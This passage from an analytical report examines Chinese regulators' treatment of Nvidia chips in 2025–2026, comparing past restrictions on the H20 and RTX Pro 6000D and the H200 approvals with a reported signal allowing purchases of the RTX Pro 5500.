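We would expect this from the arithmetic above. Small models need little communication between cards, and the tests reportedly succeeded only with small models. Neither the size of those models nor the number of cards is public, and there is no comparison of training time with an H200. "Can pretrain" could therefore describe a run that was nearly as efficient as one on data-centre chips, or one that merely finished.

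It is also unclear which cards the companies tested. Nvidia's early samples were due only in December, and a few samples would not be enough to test "large numbers" of linked cards by the 2nd. Perhaps some companies received cards earlier, or tested a similar card and applied the result to the RTX Pro 5500. The Information's subject tags for the article include the RTX Pro 6000, which would make a good stand-in, although it has faster memory and probably faster arithmetic.

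정 reported only that linking many desktop cards raises power consumption and running costs. The extra electricity can be roughly estimated for training a model with 4 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²³ operations. A thousand RTX Pro 5500 cards, at the 200 trillion useful operations per second assumed earlier for each, would finish in a little under six days and use about 80 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. Five hundred H200s would take as long and use about 47 megawatt-hours. If Nvidia has slowed the workstation card's arithmetic by 30 per cent, the thousand cards would use about 113 megawatt-hours, 2.4 times as much as the H200s.

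The extra electricity costs little. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a plausible industrial price in China, 80 megawatt-hours cost about 48,000 yuan, just over half the price of one card. Running a card at full power for a year would cost about 3,200 yuan, less than 4 per cent of what Weimob agreed to pay for it. The extra power is a bigger problem for data centres with a fixed electricity supply, which can do roughly half as much training with these cards as with H200s.

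## How did Beijing restrict Nvidia chips in 2025?

A year before MIIT's reported signal on the RTX Pro 5500, a different Chinese regulator told large technology companies to cancel their orders for another Nvidia workstation card, the RTX Pro 6000D. That instruction is the closest precedent for a decision on the new card. It was one of several measures Chinese authorities took against Nvidia between July and November 2025, the first of which concerned the H20, a data-centre chip.

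### The H20

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and purchase commitments. The Trump administration changed course in July. According to a quarterly report by Nvidia (2026), officials began granting licences in August to sell some H20s to some customers, and expected the government to receive at least 15 per cent of the revenue.

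The CAC acted before any of those licences could be used. On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington said sales could resume, it summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to get into a device.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, translated the regulator's statement. The CAC asserted that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems but did not describe any. It cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

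A bill in Congress, the Chips Security Act, would indeed have required location checks on controlled chips to catch smugglers, and a week before the summons the White House had endorsed studying the idea. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a check would show Washington roughly where a chip was, but reading the owner's data or switching the chip off would take a separate mechanism. The CAC's case therefore rested mostly on what Washington might require of Nvidia in future, and we know of no technical evidence the CAC has published about the H20s then on sale.

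Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. In August, its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that any secret control built into a chip would eventually help hackers. Its example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia had billions of dollars of sales at stake, and outsiders can't easily verify its denial because it doesn't publish its chip designs. But the post also argued against American policymakers who wanted to make such controls compulsory, so Nvidia was at least telling both governments the same thing.

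Under Chinese law, a summons is not normally a penalty. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company that fails to deal with a security defect at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American memory chip maker, in March 2023 and announced seven weeks later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and many companies that didn't have to remove them became wary of them. We know of no formal review of the H20.

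Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the past few weeks to discourage them from using the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged using it for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. For a private company that wanted H20s for a consumer chatbot, the notice was advice it could, at least in principle, ignore.

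Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and nobody has published the notices. Security may have been only part of the reason for the notices. Lutnick and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had publicly described the H20 as outdated and suggested that selling it would slow Huawei's growth in China. Geopolitechs reported that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after these remarks.

Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in late July, but the American ban is enough to explain that. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth the next quarter if "geopolitical" problems went away, though it left these sales out of its forecast. Actual sales were about $50 million, 1 to 2.5 per cent of that estimate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that large orders had never arrived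 because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Washington caused some of the delay. The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US, China's larger agendas* reported that as of mid-September, Nvidia had still not sent any H20s to China under the August deal, and the US government had not yet written rules for collecting its 15 per cent. Chinese companies that hesitated in August had reason to worry about both governments, and the sales figures don't show which concern mattered more. In early September, Reuters reported that large Chinese companies still wanted more Nvidia chips despite Beijing's discouragement.

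### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D to stay within the American limits, so it could sell the card without waiting for a licence. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) dated the launch to July 2025. Shipments began in mid-September, and in the same week the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders.

The Financial Times first reported the order on 17 September, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Bloomberg then confirmed it through its own sources. The evidence for this order is therefore stronger than the evidence for MIIT's signal a year later.

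The order's scope is less clear. The Financial Times story first referred to "all" Nvidia AI chips, but the newspaper later deleted the word "all", as Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction. By then other outlets had reported a general ban. The corrected account supports a narrower order against one card, though one stronger than the earlier advice on the H20. Nvidia told investors that it could still ship gaming and workstation cards to China at the end of April 2026. This fits a narrow order, but it doesn't establish that ByteDance or Alibaba could have bought such cards in bulk for AI.

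The CAC published neither the order nor a reason for it. According to a Financial Times report cited in McKay's *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips*, officials believed that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI processors, had become as good as those Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. Nobody reported a security complaint about the card like the one about the H20.

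#### How many cards did the order stop?

The Financial Times reported that several companies had started testing the card with the firms that build Nvidia's servers before the order. The companies reportedly planned to buy tens of thousands of cards, but it is unclear whether that was each or in total. If the total was 50,000, at the reported price of about 50,000 yuan each, Nvidia and its distributors lost sales of 2.5 billion yuan, or roughly $350 million. The reported orders for the RTX Pro 5500 in October 2026 were for at least 60 times as many cards.

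*Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*, a Reuters story from 16 September carried by The Standard, reported weaker demand. Two people who knew about procurement discussions said that buyers found the card expensive for what it did and that some major companies had decided not to order it. In tests of samples, the RTX6000D was slower than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the US had banned from sale in China but that smugglers supplied for less than half the price.

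*Nvidia's China-only RTX6000D AI chip struggles to attract buyers*, also a Reuters report, published in the Daily Star, added that Alibaba and ByteDance had held back while they waited for news about other Nvidia shipments. The Financial Times named the same two companies as having been told to cancel.

One of the accounts may be wrong about Alibaba and ByteDance, since a company can't cancel an order it never placed. But the accounts can also be reconciled, because companies often tell a supplier roughly how many units they expect to want, test a few, and sign a contract only if they like the results. A reporter who spoke to the supplier might hear about tens of thousands of cards, while one who spoke to the purchasing department might hear that it had ordered none.

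The Reuters story is more credible because it appeared a day before news of the ban, when its sources had no public ban to explain away. They may still have known about the ban, because the CAC had contacted companies that same week.

If Reuters was right, Nvidia lost fewer sales to the order than its planned production would suggest. Investment banks expected it to make between 1.5 million and 2 million cards by the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA RTX6000D Reportedly Fails to Gain Traction in China, Stock Surplus Looms* (2025). Even the more optimistic reports of demand from the large companies fell far short of that. The order also had little downside for the CAC, because the biggest potential customers were already inclined to refuse the product.

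Demand for the earlier chip was weak in 2025, yet companies have ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500s, which cost far more and have the same reported memory bandwidth. In September 2025, companies could still hope for H20s and could buy smuggled RTX 5090s. By October 2026, they had reportedly given up hope that Washington would allow anything better.

### The antitrust case

On 15 September 2025, two days before the news about the RTX Pro 6000D, China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), announced on its website that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law. CGTN, state television's English-language service, reported the finding in *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025).

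The case goes back to Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. Nvidia needed China's approval for the deal, and SAMR gave it in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of them confidential. The published conditions required Nvidia, among other things, to keep supplying Chinese customers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026).

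SAMR did not explain its finding in detail, but Nvidia later described the reasoning to investors. US export controls forced the company to offer Chinese customers weaker products than it sold elsewhere, which SAMR considered unfair discrimination and therefore a breach of the conditions. By that logic, Nvidia would break American law by selling China its best chips and Chinese law by selling it weaker ones. If Nvidia weakened the RTX Pro 5500 to comply with US rules, SAMR could make the same complaint about it, even though MIIT reportedly intends to let the card in.

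China's antitrust law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of the previous year's revenue, according to Caixin Global's *China escalates antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia over Mellanox deal* (2025). Nvidia's revenue in the financial year before the finding was about $130 billion, of which 13 per cent came from China. The maximum fine would have been about $13 billion if SAMR counted worldwide revenue, or $1.7 billion if it counted only revenue from China. But the September 2025 finding was preliminary, and SAMR imposed no fine and said it would investigate further. In its report for the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia still described the outcome as open.

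SAMR had opened the investigation on 9 December 2024, so the case can't have begun as a response to the H20 dispute. The timing of the finding, however, may have been linked to trade talks. Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) reported that the surprise announcement came while American and Chinese officials were negotiating over tariffs in Madrid. Gordon noted that China had used antitrust investigations before to show its displeasure with American trade policy. The finding did not bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, but it let Beijing decide whether and when to penalise Nvidia.

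### Ports and state-funded data centres

Companies could ignore the regulators' instructions, or buy through a smaller firm that nobody had contacted. Port inspections were initially meant to make sure that companies followed the instructions and stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, according to three people cited by the Financial Times in October 2025.

Officers later widened the checks to all advanced chips that breached US export controls, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports, FT reports*. Chinese customs was then helping to enforce American law by stopping chips that Washington had forbidden Nvidia to sell. For a company short of computing power, this was worse than either government's restrictions alone, because it threatened the supply of both smuggled cards like the RTX 5090 and the legal alternatives.

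Customs did not comment, and we know of no figures for how many chips it seized or turned back. It is also unclear whether officers used a written list of banned products, which would have helped importers of ordinary graphics cards know whether theirs were allowed.

In November, Reuters cited two sources who said the government had issued guidance requiring new data-centre projects that had received any state money to use only domestic AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Regulators had ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. The guidance applied to all foreign AI chips, including those from Nvidia's American competitors AMD and Intel.

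The guidance could cover many projects, because "any state funds" might include a small grant from a city government. But the guidance itself did not stop a private company from using foreign chips in a data centre it had paid for entirely on its own. ByteDance and Alibaba were therefore freer to use foreign chips than a state-owned telephone company. Nobody has published a list of affected projects or a count of the chips they removed.

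Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the measure as in force, with no revocation date. But the entry is based on press reports and was last updated on the day the news appeared, so it doesn't show whether officials still apply the guidance.

### Public accusations and private instructions

The measures differ in who took them, in whether anyone published them, and in what they did to trade.

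| When in 2025 | Authority | Measure | Form | Reason | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | CAC | Summoned Nvidia over the H20 | Published statement, citing three security and data laws | Suspected backdoors | Nvidia denied them; no formal review known |
| July–August | Unnamed authorities | Discouraged companies from using the H20 | Unpublished notices | No published reason | H20 sales of about $50 million from August to October, partly because of American delays |
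| 15 September | SAMR | Found that Nvidia had broken the Mellanox conditions | Published preliminary finding | Weaker products for Chinese customers, according to Nvidia | Still undecided in spring 2026 |
| Mid-September | CAC | Told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Unpublished instruction | Domestic chips were good enough, according to press reports | Companies told server suppliers to stop work |
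| September–October | Customs | Inspected chip shipments at major ports | Unpublished campaign | Enforcing the purchase guidance, according to press reports | Buying against official advice became harder; no figures |
| By November | Unnamed regulators | Barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres | Unpublished guidance | Promoting domestic chips, according to press reports | Orders to remove chips; no figures |

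The two measures that Chinese authorities announced publicly were aimed at Nvidia, and neither banned purchases. They gave the instructions that did restrict purchases privately to Chinese companies or customs officers. A government might do this because an accusation against Nvidia is useful in trade talks only if US officials hear it, and because a published import ban would be easier for the US to challenge.

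Some of the private instructions were much stricter than others. The H20 notices were mostly advisory, though firmer about government work, while the order on the RTX Pro 6000D left companies no obvious choice. The data-centre guidance depended on who had funded the building, so it could also apply to later chips, presumably including the RTX Pro 5500 unless officials made an exception. MIIT's reported signal concerned purchases by technology companies, and an approval for ByteDance would not necessarily let a state-funded data centre install the same card.

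Being a workstation card did not spare the RTX Pro 6000D from Beijing's restrictions either. It did not need a US licence, but the CAC judged it by how large companies planned to use it. The CAC would judge the RTX Pro 5500 the same way, and that card's buyers have been open about wanting it for AI.

We know of no report that the CAC has withdrawn its instruction on the RTX Pro 6000D or taken a position on the RTX Pro 5500. If that instruction still stands and MIIT approves the RTX Pro 5500, ByteDance will be allowed to buy that workstation card but not the slightly older RTX Pro 6000D.

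## How does the signal compare with the H200 approvals?

In January 2026, eight months before the reported signal on the RTX Pro 5500, Chinese ministries gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy the H200. The companies then waited about six months for the first sizeable deliveries, and in November Beijing was still keeping most of the chips out of the mainland. Purchases of the RTX Pro 5500 might stall in the same way, depending on what held up the H200. Press accounts of that delay differ on dates, quantities and which companies had permission.

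### What did Washington require?

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Reporters often describe the 25 per cent as a share of Nvidia's revenue, and JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, called it a fee, but the government collects it as an import tariff, even though the chips are bound for China.

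This works through a combination of two American rules. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, and Nvidia would normally ship the chips straight from Asia. But the Bureau of Industry and Security offered case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States, and kept the presumption of denial for shipments from anywhere else. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the US first. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation that Trump signed on 14 January, puts a 25 per cent duty on them on entry. Chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses are exempt. Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out such refunds, so the government keeps the duty on chips bound for China.

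The duty on a chip declared at $27,000, the price reported in December 2025, is $6,750. Customs charges it on the value declared at import, so if Chinese customers pay more than that value, the government's share of the revenue is below 25 per cent. Nobody has published how Nvidia and its customers divide the cost.

The 50 per cent limit on volume could also restrict sales to China. To supply ten Chinese companies with 100,000 H200s each, Nvidia would need to have shipped two million in the US.

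The exporter also has to confirm that the chips are not for military use and give BIS a list of any Chinese customers who will use them remotely. A cloud company such as Alibaba must promise not to pass on models trained on the chips to customers not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. In effect, a Chinese company has to tell the US government who its customers are, which neither the company nor Beijing is likely to welcome.

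The cap on each buyer does not appear in the published rule but comes from press reports about individual licences, which BIS does not publish. BIS may have raised the limit from 75,000 to 100,000 chips between May and August, or one of the reports may be wrong. The difference has had no practical effect so far, because known deliveries to each company are far below both numbers.

### From the January approval to the August deliveries

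The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*, a Reuters story from 28 January 2026, cited four people on the approval of more than 400,000 chips and reported that other firms were queuing. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) carried the same Reuters news but cited three people. These look like versions of one story, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

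"Approved" overstated what had happened, because officials were still deciding on the conditions. A fifth person told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning them into purchase orders. *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026) dated the approval to Wednesday 28 January, but that was the day Reuters published, and officials may have made the decision earlier. The safest reading is that the ministries had agreed in principle to let three companies buy before settling the terms.

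Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) connected the H200 approval to warmer relations ahead of Trump's planned April visit to China. If China approved the imports partly to build goodwill, the announcement would have achieved much of that purpose even if few chips followed.

In March, Huang said that Nvidia had received purchase orders from Chinese customers and was restarting production of the H200. But Beijing told companies to back away from the purchases, and when Reuters reported in May that the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, Nvidia had still not delivered any H200s.

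*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Kessler's testimony is better evidence than most in this story because he spoke on the record and his department issues the licences.

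In Liu's report that same month, officials told companies only that permission might come soon, though some accounts date Beijing's approval of imports to that report. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from November, repeated Liu's reporting that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips and that Beijing wanted companies to use the H200 for training while giving priority to Chinese processors for inference.

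The first sizeable deliveries, the 20,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent, were reported on 18 August. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of a Financial Times report, each company had received about half of them in recent weeks, and Beijing wanted both to keep the rest of their American allowance outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes China's own licensing system, in which officials decide on each import.

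No H200s had been delivered by May, but by the time MIIT's signal on the RTX Pro 5500 became public on 27 September, Beijing had moved from blocking the H200 to rationing it. The 20,000 chips known to have arrived were only 5 per cent of what the ministries had reportedly approved in January.

Deliveries continued into the autumn. In November, one of Reuters' sources said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. Three people said small quantities had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-volume imports.

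Nvidia then stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. On 17 November Colette Kress, by then the company's interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress had no current plans for further shipments and did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, as saying that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, which could refer to either the US or the Chinese government.

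Nvidia's forecasts are a poor guide to its sales in China. In August, Nvidia left revenue from data-centre computing in China out of its forecast for the coming quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion worth. The November forecast left it out again, but Kress also said that shipments had ended, which is much stronger evidence than the forecast.

### Which of the numbers conflict?

Several of the figures for the H200 seem to contradict each other mainly because they count different things.

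| Figure | What it counts | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million | Chips that Chinese companies had ordered | December 2025 |
| More than 400,000 | Chips that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had Chinese permission to buy | January 2026 |
| 75,000 or 100,000 | Chips that one company could buy under an American licence | May and August 2026 |
| Fewer than 200,000 | Chips that Beijing might approve in total | July 2026 |
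| About 10,000 | Chips that each of several companies had received on the mainland | August and November 2026 |
| About 600,000 | Chips in storage in Hong Kong | November 2026 |

The American cap was too low for the three companies to buy all 400,000 chips that Beijing approved in January. Even at 100,000 each, the higher of the two reported caps, they could have bought only 300,000. The lower Chinese figure in July may mean that Beijing had cut its January number, or that it had started a new count under new conditions. Either way, companies could not rely on the 400,000 figure.

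The lists of companies differ because the US and Chinese governments keep separate ones. The American list had ten names in May. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described a widening group of licensed buyers in July, but Reuters still reported ten in November. Beijing had approved four companies by the end of January. The main reports have named only ByteDance and Tencent as recipients, so it isn't known whether Alibaba and DeepSeek received anything.

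The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, a number Reuters attributed to two people familiar with the matter, are harder to explain. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Those sales would cover about 89,000 H200s, or fewer if they included other Hopper chips. Kessler testified that very few chips had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, so most of the stockpile could not have been there before the summer.

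Nvidia may not have recorded sales for most of the stored chips because it or its distributors still owned them. It might also have booked some as sales to server makers in other countries, and more chips could have arrived after 25 October. Or the sources may have counted chips that Nvidia had only set aside for Chinese customers. The $2.4 billion figure is more reliable because a listed company can face penalties for giving investors false figures. The stockpile may well be large, but the 600,000 figure is a rough claim.

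Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* pointed out in August that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the H200s that have to stay there. Even before counting the power needed for cooling, 600,000 H200s would use nearly three quarters of the capacity of all the territory's data centres.

### The two cases side by side

| | H200 | RTX Pro 5500 |
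|---|---|---|
| Chinese agencies | MIIT and the commerce ministry approved purchases; the NDRC set conditions and reviewed orders; customs blocked entry in January 2026 | MIIT reportedly gave the signal; no known position from the others |
| Stage reached by early December 2026 | Limited deliveries to the mainland; Nvidia has stopped shipping | Signal and orders; no known formal approval; first samples due in December |
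| Companies | Four with Chinese approval by January; ten with American approval by May | ByteDance and Alibaba named in September; Tencent among the buyers in October |
| Volume China would allow | More than 400,000 in January; fewer than 200,000 in July | Unknown |
| Chinese conditions | Training preferred; most chips to stay outside the mainland | None reported; MIIT asked about intended uses |
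| American licence | Required for each sale, with a cap per buyer and a 25 per cent tariff | Industry executives expected none |
| Price | About $27,000 in December 2025; much more on the Chinese market by October 2026 | About $11,400 in the October orders |
| Main obstacle | Beijing's permission to import | Nvidia's supply, if Beijing approves |

The September signal most resembles what officials told companies about the H200 in July. Both times, officials said they expected to give permission, but no written approval is known to have followed either statement at the time it was made. The January approval was further along, at least nominally, because it included a total number of chips.

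The price gap between the two cards has widened since the previous winter. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cited a university that agreed in October to buy two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000. By the end of that month, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for eight-chip H200 servers, about three times the price a year earlier, although nobody has confirmed a sale. At about 86,000 yuan each, five RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards cost slightly less than the university agreed to pay for one H200, and together they have three times the memory and almost 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. The H200 offered more bandwidth for the money at its official price, but a Chinese company that has to pay the market price gets a better deal from the RTX Pro 5500, at least for inference.

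The volumes also differ less than the chips do. The three companies had ordered more than three million cards by October, which match about 870,000 H200s in total memory bandwidth. If Beijing approved all of those orders, it would let in more than twice the inference capacity it reportedly approved in January and over four times the limit reported in July. If officials allowed each company only the equivalent of 10,000 H200s, each could buy roughly 34,000 cards, whereas ByteDance was reportedly considering a million.

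### Will the new signal stall for the same reasons?

By May 2026 at the latest, Beijing's refusal to let the chips in was the main cause of the delay. Washington had approved ten buyers, and Nvidia had chips to sell. Lutnick blamed the Chinese government and had an obvious interest in doing so, but the later stockpile in Hong Kong and the small deliveries to the mainland support his claim.

That cause could easily recur, because MIIT's encouragement does not commit the other agencies. There are no known reports that the NDRC has agreed to purchases of the RTX Pro 5500 or that customs has been instructed to admit the card.

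The condition about use could be a bigger obstacle for the RTX Pro 5500 than it was for the H200. In July officials reportedly wanted companies to reserve the H200 for training and to favour Chinese processors for inference. Buyers want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference, so applying the July policy to it would discourage the use behind most of the orders. MIIT asked companies what they would use the cards for, so it presumably knew this when it gave the signal. It may have been willing to relax the policy, but the other agencies would have to agree.

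Beijing's compromise of keeping most H200 chips in Hong Kong would not work for the RTX Pro 5500 at the scale of the October orders. Three million cards at 600 watts each would need 1,800 megawatts before cooling, about three times the capacity of Hong Kong's data centres. Officials would have to let most of the cards into the mainland, send them to data centres elsewhere, or accept that companies could not use them.

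Much of the American part of the delay should disappear if the card needs no individual licence. Nvidia could ship it directly from Asia without paying the tariff, and buyers would not have to disclose their customers to BIS. This would remove one reason for companies to hesitate. But it would not have been enough to end the H200's delay, which continued after the US granted the licences.

The advantage also depends on BIS not requiring a licence for the card. If BIS did require one, Nvidia might not be able to use the H200's easier route. The January rule's summary limits that route to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500 eight months later.

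Nvidia already had H200s in stock while Beijing was deciding whether to admit them, so each month of delay kept available chips from buyers. Commercial deliveries of the RTX Pro 5500, by contrast, will not begin until the first quarter of 2027. About six months passed between the January approval of the H200 and the summer deliveries. If the same delay followed the September signal, it would end in late March 2027, and buyers would lose at most about one quarter's supply.

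The first 20,000 H200 chips arrived within weeks of the July signal, which suggests a shorter wait for the RTX Pro 5500. But by July, officials had been discussing the H200 with companies since December. The RTX Pro 5500 may arrive about as quickly if the ministries and the NDRC reuse the conditions they agreed for the H200, but it would take longer if they have to settle the conditions from the beginning.

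The H200 is therefore a better guide to how many cards Beijing might let in than to when they will arrive. Officials first approved 400,000 chips, then reportedly considered fewer than half as many, and had allowed about 10,000 per company by the autumn. They could treat the RTX Pro 5500 more generously because it is weaker, but one encouraging message from MIIT is little evidence that they will. Even a first delivery in early 2027 would not mean that large-scale imports will follow. Three months after ByteDance and Tencent received their first 10,000 H200s, Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports of that chip.

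## Why would Beijing admit the card while promoting domestic chips?

The Chinese government has not publicly said that it intends to let companies buy the RTX Pro 5500, or explained why it would. ChinaTechNews's *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) noted that MIIT had made no public comment by 27 September, when the news came out, and we know of no official explanation since then. Any account of Beijing's motives is therefore inferred from what officials did, when they did it, and the state of the Chinese chip market at the time.

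The reported decision goes against the previous year's policy. In September 2025 the CAC told companies to drop a similar card. By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales that December, Beijing had switched to encouraging companies to use Chinese chips, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

Officials may have concluded that Chinese chipmakers couldn't meet demand, or that a card suited to inference would do little harm to Chinese training chips. They may have wanted to please Washington around two visits by the countries' leaders. They may also have felt safe letting the card in because they could approve purchases one by one and attach conditions. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about 2027.

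### Can Chinese chipmakers meet the demand?

Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company was limiting sales abroad because it struggled to meet demand in China, as 정 reported. Huawei was giving up foreign sales, which lends the claim some credibility, even though a chipmaker may want its product to seem in demand. In the same month, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) described the company as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

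According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Xu also claimed that Huawei's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect. Outselling Nvidia is much easier than replacing it. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cited an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, that Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with reports that its share had fallen to about zero by the end of that year, unless Wang's figure includes the H20s sold before April. If a 55 per cent share did disappear, the other suppliers would have to sell 2.2 times as much to keep the market the same size. Wang said they would have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stopped supplying the H20 and H200 altogether.

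We know of no reliable count of the chips Huawei has made in 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in the coming year. A die is a single piece of silicon, and some Ascend chips combine two, so the plan implied between 800,000 and 1.6 million finished chips. Even if Huawei reached the top of that range and every chip matched the Ascend 950PR, a year's output would have the memory bandwidth of about 1.8 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, while ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million by October.

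Huawei can't simply make more processors, because it depends on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank Investment Banking Group, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The capacity figure probably covers the whole company, which mostly makes simpler chips on older production lines, so it is weak evidence about AI processors. The waiting times are stronger evidence, but Ho was speaking in late November, after new US restrictions had sent Chinese companies looking for domestic chips, and the queue may have been shorter in September.

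Memory is another likely constraint. The US has restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024. Huawei has developed its own HBM for its newest chips, but how much it can produce is unknown. The RTX Pro 5500 would add computing power without using SMIC's capacity or Chinese HBM, since TSMC makes its processor and its memory is GDDR7.

Electricity is less of a constraint. China generates more than twice as much as the US, which helps because the RTX Pro 5500 needs more power than an H200 to do the same work.

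Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting computing power abroad. Wang estimated that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of the computing power they use. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had projected that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. (The H100 is the H200's predecessor, with the same arithmetic speed and less memory.) The three million cards in the October orders would equal roughly 1 to 1.4 million H100s, depending on whether one compares arithmetic or memory bandwidth. If Nvidia could deliver them all, they would provide about as much computing power inside China as companies were expected to be renting abroad at the end of 2026.

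In November the US made such rentals much harder. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the loss of access "sets everyone back in China", and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. These restrictions came too late to explain the September signal, but they give Beijing a stronger reason to follow through on it.

A chip shortage alone doesn't easily explain why Beijing kept out the H200s in Hong Kong. If it mainly wanted more computing power, it could have let in the roughly 600,000 chips that Reuters' sources said were waiting there. Those chips have as much memory bandwidth as about two million RTX Pro 5500 cards, and buyers wouldn't have had to wait until 2027. The 600,000 figure is shaky, but even a third as many would have added a lot of computing power. Since officials preferred to leave the chips in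 storage, they must care about something besides the shortage.

Beijing may be admitting the card partly to avoid American conditions. If the RTX Pro 5500 needs no US licence, Beijing can relieve the shortage without the customer disclosures and tariff that come with the H200. No Chinese official is known to have given this as a reason.

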